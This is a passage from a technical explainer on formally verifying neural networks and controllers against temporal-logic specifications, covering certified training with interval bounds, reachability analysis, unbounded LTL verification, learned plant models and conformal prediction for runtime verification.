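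The correction is unnecessary if the smooth function never overestimates ρ. Leung and colleagues also give a version of the maximum that averages the values with softmax weights. An average is never above the largest value, so combining this maximum with the log-sum-exp minimum gives a result that never exceeds ρ. The softmax version of the minimum can be too high. For the values 0.3 and −0.1 with k = 1, it gives 0.06, although the true minimum is −0.1. Leung and colleagues' integral operator, which adds up weighted values over a time window, has the same weakness because high values at some steps can offset a failure at another.

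Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use the smoothed formula only for their ranking, and then enforce the exact atoms. With their k = 8, a smooth maximum over eight possible goals can be too high by 0.26, which is 13 times the safety margin they require. A falsifier can likewise search with the smooth function and compute the exact ρ for every promising input, which takes hardly any extra time once the trace is available.

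## Can a network be trained so that a cheap bound is enough?

Verified training makes the certified lower bound ω part of the training objective, so the weights move towards values at which even interval bounds can prove the formula. The methods described so far keep the network fixed and search for a bound tight enough to prove the formula.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both output x, and the network computes

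y = 1 + wh₁ − wh₂

for some weight w ≥ 0. The last two terms cancel, so y is 1 for every input, whatever w is. Interval propagation lets h₁ and h₂ vary separately and gives the lower bound 1 − w. With w = 3 the bound is −2, which does not prove the requirement y ≥ 0. With w = 0.5 it is 0.5, which does. Both networks compute the same function, so training can move from one to the other at no cost to the task.

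### The loss

Dathathri trains the network to minimise

L − λ · min(ω, τ).

Here L is the usual task loss, λ is the weight given to the formula, and τ is a positive threshold. A program can differentiate the interval rules for the network and the formula, so gradient descent can raise ω just as it lowers L.

Taking the minimum with τ removes any reward for raising ω above τ. In the example with τ = 0.2, the formula's term pushes w down to 0.8 and then has no further effect. Without this clipping, training could keep giving up task performance for a larger margin, and the result would depend heavily on λ. Dathathri introduced the clipping to avoid having to balance the two losses carefully. A positive τ also lets ω fall slightly on a new input without becoming negative.

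A low loss does not by itself prove that the network satisfies the formula, because the formula enters the loss only as a penalty. The verifier still has to compute ω for the trained network. In the captioning task, it has to do this for every new image, since each image has its own input set.

### Awkward gradients and a gradual start

The nested minima and maxima that make it hard to search for violations also make ω hard to raise. For the earlier formula G[0,1] F[0,2] (q ≥ 0), with lower bounds of −1, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 on the atom at steps 0 to 3, ω is −0.1, the bound at step 1. The gradient therefore acts only on step 1, although raising the bound at step 2 would also help. If an update pushes the bound at step 1 below −0.2, the gradient switches abruptly to step 2. In the robot's formula, only one time step in the worst of the eleven windows affects the gradient.

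Early in training, the boxes can also become so wide after a few steps that ω is far below zero and the formula's term overwhelms the task loss.

Dathathri deals with both problems with a curriculum that starts with a small part of S and gradually enlarges it. If the starting part is a single point, every interval has zero width and ω equals the robustness value ρ. Training then first improves individual traces and only later has to keep robustness above zero across whole boxes of traces. For the robot, the boxes start at the centres of the cells and grow to 0.015 in each direction over the first 70,000 training steps, while λ rises from 0 to 1.5. Gowal and colleagues had used a similar schedule for image classifiers.

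### Captions that end in time

The first of the 2020 experiments used the digit-captioning network. For an image with n digits, the formula is

F[0,n] (the end marker scores at least as high as every other symbol).

The specification must hold for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Dathathri compared verified training with standard training and with adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the training images and trains the network on the changed images.

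| ε | Training | Correct symbols | Images verified by interval bounds | Images on which an attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Verified | 94.9% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 94.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Standard | 95.9% | 0% | 33.5% |
| 0.3 | Verified | 94.4% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 90.0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | Standard | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Verified | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
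| 0.5 | Adversarial | 75.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Standard | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.3, verified training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 percentage points and made the formula provable for 98.7% of them. For the other 1.3%, there was neither a proof nor a counterexample. The adversarially trained networks also withstood almost every attack, but interval bounds could not verify the formula for any image. Their lower accuracy is harder to interpret because Dathathri used a simpler recurrent network with ReLUs for that baseline, as adversarial training worked poorly on gated networks.

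The results at ε = 0.5 look surprisingly good, since a change of that size can turn any image into a uniform grey. A classifier could not keep its label under such changes, because the same grey image would need every label. The captioning formula creates no such conflict, because it forbids only captions that are too long. The network can satisfy it for every original image by giving a grey image a caption of at most one digit, and Dathathri reports that it does this. The certificate therefore guarantees that the caption ends in time, but not that its digits are correct.

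### A robot that always reaches a charger

The second experiment used the cleaning robot and its formula G[0,10] F[0,3] c. Dathathri trained five controllers with each of three methods. All three used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible move. One used it alone, one added rewards to encourage recharging (reward shaping), and one added the verified-training loss. The table shows the average percentage of cells for which interval bounds proved the formula, for starting positions up to ε from the cell's centre in each direction.

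| Training | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1.0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 77.6% | 64.9% | 15.8% | 12.85 |
| Reward shaping | 100% | 83.2% | 74.3% | 39.1% | 12.76 |
| Verified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.71 |

The million simulated runs described earlier produced no violation with any controller, so the difference between 15.8% and 100% reflects what interval bounds could prove. It is not evidence that the standard controllers left the robot stranded more often. Rewards differed by about 1%, which is less than the variation between controllers trained the same way.

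The verified controllers passed at ε = 1.0 although their training had only covered ε = 0.015, partly because the verifier divides each large square into 100 smaller ones, which are only about seven times as wide as the training boxes. The room's layout probably helps too. Cells are 5 units wide and every move is 5 units long, so a robot that starts slightly off-centre stays off-centre by the same amount unless it hits a wall. The box of possible positions widens only if the bounds on the controller's scores allow more than one move. Training therefore mainly has to make the best move clear throughout each small box. Similar success would be harder to achieve in a plant that stretches or rotates the box at every step.

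Even at ε = 1.0, the squares cover only 16% of the room, and the certificates do not apply to starting positions outside the squares.

### A language model that does not repeat itself

The third experiment used the rule against producing a common word twice in a row, over the nearly 26 million openings described earlier. The network was a GRU with two layers of 64 units and a vocabulary of 2,500 words, trained on a small collection of Shakespeare.

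Dathathri compared verified training with standard training and with a simpler method. The simpler method samples openings during training and penalises the network when its continuation of an opening has a low robustness value. The table reports perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts the next word of unseen text. A network that always assigned equal probability to 150 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 150.

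| Training | Perplexity | Openings that led to a repetition | Forward passes needed to check all openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 153.63 | 17.9 million | 25.7 million |
| Penalty on sampled openings | 174.89 | 0 | 25.7 million |
| Verified | 228.91 | 0 | About 2 |

The standard network repeated a common word after 69% of the openings, so here training fixed a real fault as well as making the formula provable. But verified training raised perplexity by 49%, compared with 14% for the penalty on samples. The two methods gave equally strong guarantees, because S is finite and Dathathri could test every opening.

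The verified network's advantage is that the interval check took under 0.4 seconds. Many people would accept a 50-minute exhaustive search to get a better language model. But adding one more position with 20 possible words to the openings would extend the search to about 17 hours. If S contains a continuous range of inputs, as in the other two experiments, an exhaustive search is impossible.

Part of the rise in perplexity may come from the bound rather than the formula. The formula would allow a common word at step 3 after some openings and at step 4 after others, but interval bounds have to rule one out at the same steps for every opening. This limits how far the verified network's continuation can depend on the opening.

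### What training for a loose bound costs

The same loss of accuracy can occur in a very small network. The earlier network for |x| satisfies the requirement 1.5 − y ≥ 0, but interval bounds give it an ω of −0.5. Training could raise ω to 0 by multiplying the output by 0.75, but the network would then compute 0.75|x| and be wrong by up to 0.25. The original network was already correct, and the triangle relaxation could have verified it unchanged.

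In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe how interval-based training restricts image classifiers so severely that it reduces their effective capacity and their accuracy on ordinary images.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so the restriction does not come from what such networks can represent. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites this result and notes that the networks people obtain in practice fall far short of it. A suitable network may be very large, or hard for gradient descent to find.

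### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

An obvious remedy is to train with a tighter bound, which would require fewer unnecessary changes to the network. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it could certify on a normally trained network as the allowed pixel changes grew.

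| Bound used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for the uncertain ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound gave the best result. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, it can certify every network that the looser one can, on the same images. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with the tighter bound. hBox is always at least as tight as intervals but still did worse, so the problem has to lie in the optimisation.

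One cause is that some tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Balauca and colleagues give the example

y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1.

For any w up to 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and interval bounds give this value exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, chosen by comparing the lower and upper limits of the ReLU's input. If w is zero or negative, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the lower bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient points towards larger w. Lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient does not reflect this jump.

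Jovanović and colleagues identify a second cause, which they call sensitivity. Some tighter bounds vary in a complicated way as the weights change, which makes gradient descent more likely to get stuck.

Balauca and colleagues smooth out the jumps in the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised the share of images certified after training with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, from 90.0% to 91.9%. Interval training reached 91.2% without smoothing and 90.5% with it. Training with tighter bounds can therefore produce better networks if the loss is smooth enough to optimise, though the gain over interval training without smoothing was 0.7 percentage points.

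These results concern classifiers, whose requirements involve no temporal operators. For an STL formula, ω is continuous, like the interval bounds, because minima and maxima of continuous functions are continuous. But the formula adds a kink at every point where the atom that determines ω's value changes. Interval bounds are therefore less smooth in Dathathri's setting than in image classification, and smoothing might help there even without a tighter bound, though none of these experiments tested that.

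### Certified training for images since then

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading methods are still built on interval bounds. Many of them, however, no longer use these bounds soundly during training. SABR finds a harmful input by gradient search and sends a small box around it through the network, instead of the whole input set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at a harmful input. Both methods constrain the network less, but ω may remain negative after training, in which case a slower verifier has to provide the certificate.

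In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared these methods with plain interval training and CROWN-IBP. Most earlier papers had reported one setting per method, which hides the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and the share of images certified. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials per method and task, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

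On small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best results. With changes of up to 8/255, all four methods performed about equally well. Plain intervals were among the best choices when ordinary accuracy mattered most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled since the first interval-based methods, and that earlier papers understated the older methods' performance by tuning them badly.

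The final check of all these networks used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the SABR networks on the easier photograph task, this took 1,585 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds reduced the total to 227 hours and gave the same ranking of settings. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should return to the original aim of making networks quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

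Their criticism of single settings also applies to the 2020 language experiment, which gives one perplexity figure per method, for one choice of λ and τ. Testing other choices might have produced a verified network with a perplexity closer to 175, or shown that higher perplexity is unavoidable with interval bounds.

### Training controllers with reachable sets

Most recent work on training controllers for STL formulas uses sampled traces, not certified bounds. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) raises the average robustness value over a set of starting states, minus a penalty on control effort. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) also averages over sampled trajectories, and adds a final layer to the controller that enforces safety constraints on each action.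 An average can be positive even when the controller violates the formula from some starting states. For example, two starting states with values of 0.5 and −0.1 have an average of 0.2, although the second is a violation.

Junnarkar and colleagues instead train on the worst states that a gradient search can find, then run α,β-CROWN on the resulting controller. This training does not favour controllers that can be verified with little compute, so the proof relies on a compute-intensive verifier.

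Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, are closer to Dathathri's approach. At every training step, they use CROWN to compute a box that contains all the states the system can reach at each time step. The loss has separate terms for the distance of these boxes from the goal, their overlap with the goal and the obstacles, and their volume. The task, reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, could also be an STL formula:

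F[0,T] (in the goal region) ∧ G[0,T] (outside every obstacle).

Using ω for this formula would give a single number whose sign shows whether the system meets the requirement, but whose gradient comes from one time step. The loss of Chaudhury and colleagues adds up terms from all time steps, so its gradient acts on all of them. However, someone has to choose a weight for each term, and a low total does not guarantee that the system meets the requirement, so the training program also checks the requirement itself.

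One test system was a unicycle model that had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal within 24 steps, starting anywhere in a small box. With a linear controller, the simulated paths avoided the obstacles, but CROWN's bounding boxes overlapped one of them, so CROWN could not prove the system safe. With a network of three hidden layers (16, 32 and 16 units), the bounding boxes avoided the obstacles too. The method also worked on a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps, using a network with 96 hidden units.

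Chaudhury and colleagues also isolated the effect of training for tight bounds by training two unicycle controllers with different weights on the volume of the boxes, 4 and 0.05. The two controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but CROWN's boxes were much smaller for the one trained with a weight of 4. As in the example at the start of this section, training made the system easier to verify without noticeably changing its behaviour.

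Shen and Chou apply the idea to learned plant models as well as controllers. They add a penalty on the total width of the reachable boxes to the usual prediction or tracking error. Their curriculum lengthens the horizon from one step to the full length and shrinks the starting box, whereas Dathathri's enlarges it. They tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 1,000 random starting sets. Performance fell only slightly, and the reachable sets became much smaller.

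Computing reachable sets is now fast enough to repeat many times during training. For a group of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, Shen and Chou computed bounds for 100 time steps in 0.2 seconds, and the bounds on position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 simulated runs. They tested only the bounds on this system, and tested certified training on a single quadrotor with 12 state variables.

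### Beyond the horizon used in training

A network with tight bounds over the training horizon may have loose bounds over a longer one. Shen and Chou measured the ratio of the certified sets' volume to the sampled sets' volume on the quadrotor task. For the learned plant model, which advances in discrete steps, the median ratio rose only from 1.3 at the original horizon to 1.9 at five times that length. For the controller in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the runs in which the bounds became infinite, up to 42% of the total. Dividing the starting sets into eight pieces reduced the final ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

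Xie and Alanwar found a related problem in recurrent networks that read text. Some parts of the state in Mamba and in a simplified gated network called minGRU forget so slowly that their intervals barely widen over a short training text. A loss computed on short texts therefore does little to limit this widening, and the bounds can become loose on longer texts. Xie and Alanwar addressed this by training with a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a passage before the text. On one task, small minGRU networks trained this way classified over 80% of texts correctly in every run. Including the repeated passage changed the share of texts that could be certified by only a few percentage points. Mamba networks fell below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

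The minGRU networks lost memory as a result. After 4,096 further words or word pieces, their state contained no detectable trace of the text. Like the captioning network that reads at most one digit in a grey image, they met the requirement partly by ignoring their input, which the requirement allowed.

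## What does a certificate assume about time, the environment and chance?

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical model. The formulation used so far assumes that the model runs for a fixed number of steps, the plant follows known equations, each input leads to exactly one trace, and the formula expresses what its author wanted. If any of these assumptions is false, the real system can fail even though the proof is correct.

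### Between one step and the next

Suppose a robot must always stay out of a wet patch between positions 2 and 3, and it drives in a straight line from 0 to 5 in one step. The robot drives through the patch, but the trace still satisfies the formula with ρ = 2, because the robot is 2 units away from the patch at both ends of the step.

A speed limit makes it possible to allow for this. Every moment is within half a step of the nearest sample, so an atom whose value changes by at most v per step can fall at most v/2 below its value at that sample. Here v = 5, which gives a lower bound of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The robot reaches this value at position 2.5, half a unit inside the patch. A certificate for "always" carries over to continuous time if its margin is at least v/2, and sampling twice as often halves the margin it needs. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average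 Space Robustness* (2016) notes that such inferences need conditions on both the sampling and the signal. According to *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013), Fainekos and colleagues bounded the error in the robustness value for signals sampled densely enough for the formula.

"Eventually" is easier, since a success at a sample is also a success in continuous time. Nesting "eventually" inside "always" brings the problem back. Suppose the cleaning robot touches a charger at steps 0 and 4 and at no moment in between. At the sampled steps, it is always true that the robot reaches a charger within three steps. But just after step 0, the next charge is almost four steps away, so in continuous time only the weaker limit of four steps holds. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) gives corrections of this kind. For an "until" with limits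 of l and u steps, one of its translations uses (l − 2)δ and (u + 1)δ, where δ is the sampling period. With δ = 0.1 seconds, limits of 3 and 5 steps become 0.1 and 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3 and 0.5.

A verifier can also bound the state at every moment. In Shen and Chou's continuous-time method, the controller updates its output at the start of each control interval and holds it constant until the next. The method uses CROWN to bound this output, then computes a flowpipe, a tube containing every state the plant can pass through during the interval. A lower bound on an atom over the whole tube also covers the moments between samples, so the wet patch would show up in the bound.

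### Longer horizons

Sampling more often means more steps for the same length of time, and the bounds can widen at every step. Chaudhury and colleagues describe a trade-off between bounding one step at a time, which takes less computation, and bounding all T steps together, which gives tighter bounds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the names "concrete" and "symbolic" reachability for these two methods.

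Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example. A recurrent network has a memory z, which starts at 0. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and replaces z with

ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z ).

The first inner ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the interval method's upper limit on z rises to 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. But z actually stays at 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂. If the requirement is z ≤ 2, the interval method can prove it for the first two steps but not for the third. An integer program over all three steps can prove it for the third as well, but adding more steps would never prove that z ≤ 2 holds for ever.

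### Requirements with no end

Hosseini and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic related to STL whose operators have no time limits, so "always" means for ever and "eventually" means at some point, however late. As in STL, the atoms are inequalities on real quantities, but the method only decides whether a formula is true and doesn't compute a robustness value. Several controllers with memory can act at once, and the environment may respond to the same action in more than one way, for example because of wind.

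Earlier methods for recurrent controllers relied on a fixed horizon. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolled the recurrent network into a feed-forward one and passed the result to an integer-programming solver. For a controller with 16 hidden units, the problem grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight, even with the better of the paper's two ways of unrolling. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) reduced this growth by defining each step's constraints in terms of the step before. It also added a test for "always C", which checks whether, from every state that satisfies C, every action the controller could take after any history within C leads only to states that satisfy C. If so, no run that starts in C can leave it.

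This test can fail even when the requirement holds. For example, the earlier plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, and the requirement could be that both coordinates stay between −1 and 1. The state (1, 1) satisfies this, but its successor, (0, 1.41), does not. But if all runs start in the square with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, they never come near (1, 1) and always meet the requirement.

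The 2025 method therefore searches for an invariant, which is a set that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the invariant satisfies φ, then "always φ" holds. One search begins with the starting states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. In the rotation example, the first step adds the same square turned by 45 degrees. The second step turns it back into the original square, so the search ends. No coordinate in these two squares exceeds 0.71, which proves that the requirement always holds.

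A second search starts with all possible states and tracks which states they can reach. Suppose a plant halves its position p at each step, p can be anything from −8 to 8, and the requirement is |p| ≤ 2. After two steps, p is between −2 and 2 in every run and stays there, so only the first two positions need a separate check.

To disprove "eventually φ", Hosseini and colleagues look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without satisfying φ. The run can then repeat that loop forever. The state has to include the controller's memory, because the controller's action may depend on that memory as well as on the system's position. In the rotation example, every run returns to its starting point after eight steps without reaching a first coordinate of 1, so no run ever reaches it.

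| Requirement | How to prove it | How to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | An invariant in which φ holds | A run that violates φ at some step |
| Eventually φ | All runs reach φ within some number of steps | A lasso, or an invariant in which φ never holds |

The lasso algorithm as printed in the paper can report a loop where none exists. It compares the sets of states reachable at two different steps and stops if they overlap, but the shared state may belong to two different runs. If x starts between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at each step, the first two sets, [0, 1] and [1, 2], share the value 1, yet no run repeats a state and every run eventually reaches 10. A correct test must require that a single run visits the same state twice.

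Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every LTL formula for such systems, so any search needs a depth limit and may end with "unknown".

### Solving the constraints

Each of these searches depends on which states the system can reach. The program first uses bound propagation, which carries limits on the environment and on the controllers' memory from one step to the next. If this is inconclusive, the program builds an integer program.

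Adaptive splitting connects the two by using the propagated bounds to fix the case of as many ReLUs as possible before the solver starts. In the memory example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no binary variable. A lasso search always needs the integer program, because bounds that are too wide can overlap even where no real run returns to an earlier state. In an invariant search, wide bounds can still prove "always φ", but a violation inside them may not be real.

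Hosseini and colleagues first tested "always" on Cart Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole's angle θ had to stay at or below a limit. The program took under 3 seconds per limit to show that a controller with one layer of 16 units failed for all four limits. It took 5 to 12 seconds per limit to prove that a controller with two layers of 16 met all four. For one layer of 32, it proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds but ran out of time at 10,000 seconds for π/30 and π/10. The π/40 proof made those two searches unnecessary, because a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within any larger limit.

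Searches for "eventually" requirements took longer. On a task where a pendulum must swing upright, searches of up to 20 steps took between half a minute and 3 minutes for a controller with 10 units. For a controller with two layers of 10 units, three of the four searches timed out.

For a simulated lunar lander, the task was to determine whether the craft's tilt would be within a limit after a given number of steps. Bound propagation alone was enough for the first two steps and took almost no time. At ten steps, the full method took 396 to 553 seconds, while the 2023 method took 1,392 to 2,241. That is a speedup of 3.5 to 4 times, although the paper describes it as about tenfold. The 2019 unrolling method timed out from the sixth step on.

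In the last test, two or four agents had to cover landmarks, with time limits of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The paper reports that the formula for reaching a landmark and staying there held, while the one for always returning to a landmark failed. This is impossible with the printed time limits, because staying that long would also satisfy the formula for returning, so the two labels are probably swapped.

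For tasks that repeat, an invariant only has to hold once per cycle. In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, Wang and Zhu divide a task, such as driving back and forth between two places, into stages. They train a controller for each stage and prove that it takes every state in the stage's starting region to the next region within a fixed number of steps. If the last stage ends inside the region where the first began, the cycle can continue forever. They did this because ordinary reachability analysis needs extremely precise approximations over long horizons.

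The same idea could extend the cleaning robot's certificate beyond its 13-step horizon. To prove that the robot meets the requirement forever, it would be enough to find a set of charging positions from which the robot always returns to the set within four steps.

### A proof about a model of the plant

Cart Pole's equations are nonlinear because of gravity and rotation, and Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear approximations. Akintunde and colleagues replaced their pendulum with a ReLU network. Both groups' proofs therefore hold only for these substitutes.

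If the true equations are known, a verifier can enclose each nonlinear function between an upper and a lower bound, as *FABRIC* does. The computed set of reachable states then contains those of the original equations too. A plant model learned from data needs a bound on its error instead. Tsujio and colleagues write the real system as

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ,

where g is the learned model, uₜ the control signal and eₜ an error no larger than a known limit ē. At every step they enlarge the reachable set by this limit, so that it also contains the states of the real system.

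How much tightness this costs depends on the closed loop. Suppose that one step of the model can turn a distance d between two states into at most Ld. After n steps, the real and modelled states can then differ by up to

ē(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ē = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 11.3 |

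A controller that pulls states together limits the error. With L = 0.5, a requirement with a margin of 0.3 would still hold after any number of steps, but with L = 1 the error exceeds that margin at the fourth step. In the first reach-and-avoid experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, the margin was only 0.015 over 100 steps, so even a small error in the learned plant could cancel it.

The limit ē has to hold for every state and control signal that can occur. Tsujio and colleagues assume someone supplies it. A low average error on test data is not enough, because the model may be much less accurate in a region the tests missed.

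The same correction works when the controller is approximated. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) studies controllers that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem. It replaces the controller with a network, computes a box of reachable states for the resulting system, and adds a ball that covers the distance to the original system's path.

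### Inputs that are not equally likely

The minimisation does not weight inputs in S by their probability, so one violating input makes the minimum negative even if it would occur only once in a billion runs.

The formulation also assumes that the input determines the trace. Dathathri's language model meets this assumption because it always picks the word with the highest score. If it instead drew words at random with their softmax probabilities, every word could appear at every step, so a repeated common word would always be possible. A verifier can treat a disturbance with known limits, such as wind up to a certain strength, as an extra input and minimise over it too. Gaussian noise has no limits, so the worst case is often a violation that would practically never happen. In such cases, it is more useful to ask how probable a violation is.

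Repeated testing gives the simplest answer. If n independent runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the cleaning robot's million violation-free runs, this bound is about 3 in a million, provided that future starting positions come from the same distribution. A certificate doesn't depend on that condition and rules out even the rare violations that testing leaves possible.

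### Conformal prediction

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, estimate during a run whether that run will satisfy its formula. A predictor, such as a recurrent network, forecasts the rest of the trace from the part observed so far. The forecast gives a predicted robustness value ρ̂, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns past errors into a limit on the new one:

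1. Collect K complete runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each run, compute the error ρ̂ − ρ. It is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Let C be the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a new run is at most C, so the true robustness value is at least ρ̂ − C. If ρ̂ is above C, the method predicts that the run will satisfy the formula.

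The argument uses only the ranks of the errors. If the new run and the K old ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors. With K = 19 and δ = 0.05, C is the largest of the 19 old errors, and the new error has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite C would give this guarantee. The argument doesn't require a plant model, a network small enough to verify, or an accurate predictor, although a poor predictor has large errors and therefore a large C.

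Lindemann and colleagues also propose an indirect version, which puts a ball around the predicted state at each future step. It takes the lowest value of each atom within the ball and combines these values with minima and maxima, as in the definition of ω. This helps identify which part of the formula is at risk. But all the balls must contain the true states at once, so each of the H future steps is allowed a failure probability of only δ/H. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

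Both versions were tested on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, using 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The direct version's error was within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and neither version wrongly predicted success. The indirect version gave lower, more cautious estimates.

A second test used a simulated car with noisy steering that had to stay near the centre of its lane. The 200 calibration runs for each of two controllers were enough only for the direct version. For each controller, the error was within C in 95 of 100 runs. In one run, the method wrongly predicted that the car would stay in its lane.

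### What the probability refers to

The 95% is an average over all runs and over the random choice of calibration runs, so fewer than 95% of the runs with a favourable prediction may succeed. If only 10% of runs receive a favourable prediction, half of those runs could fail, because the guarantee allows 5% of all runs to receive a wrongly favourable prediction.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Calibration runs from dry roads don't justify a prediction on ice, because the new run comes from a different distribution. A worst-case certificate, by contrast, holds for any distribution over S, but it applies on ice only if S and the plant model include what happens there.

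The interval rules for STL also work with statistical limits on the signal, as in *pacSTL*. If the limits contain the whole signal with 95% probability, the resulting lower bound on ρ holds with at least 95% probability.

### A correct proof of the wrong formula

A formula can leave out part of what its author wanted. Akintunde and colleagues tested a controller that had to keep a pendulum upright. Their formula required the pendulum's angle to be greater than −ε after n steps, where negative angles are to the left. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the solver found a real fault, in which the controller pushed an upright pendulum to the left three times in a row. But a controller that let the pendulum fall to the right would have satisfied the formula. The Cart Pole formula, as printed, has the same gap, since it limits the angle on only one side.

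Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that behaving "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity". One of their own examples shows how small the slip can be. A robot must never enter a conference room while it is busy, which they write as

□ busy ⇒ ¬ inside.

By the usual rules of precedence, "always" (□) in □busy ⇒ ¬ inside applies only to "busy". The formula then means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not inside it at the start. If the room is free at even one moment, the formula is satisfied even if the robot enters during every meeting. The intended rule needs brackets: □(busy ⇒ ¬ inside).
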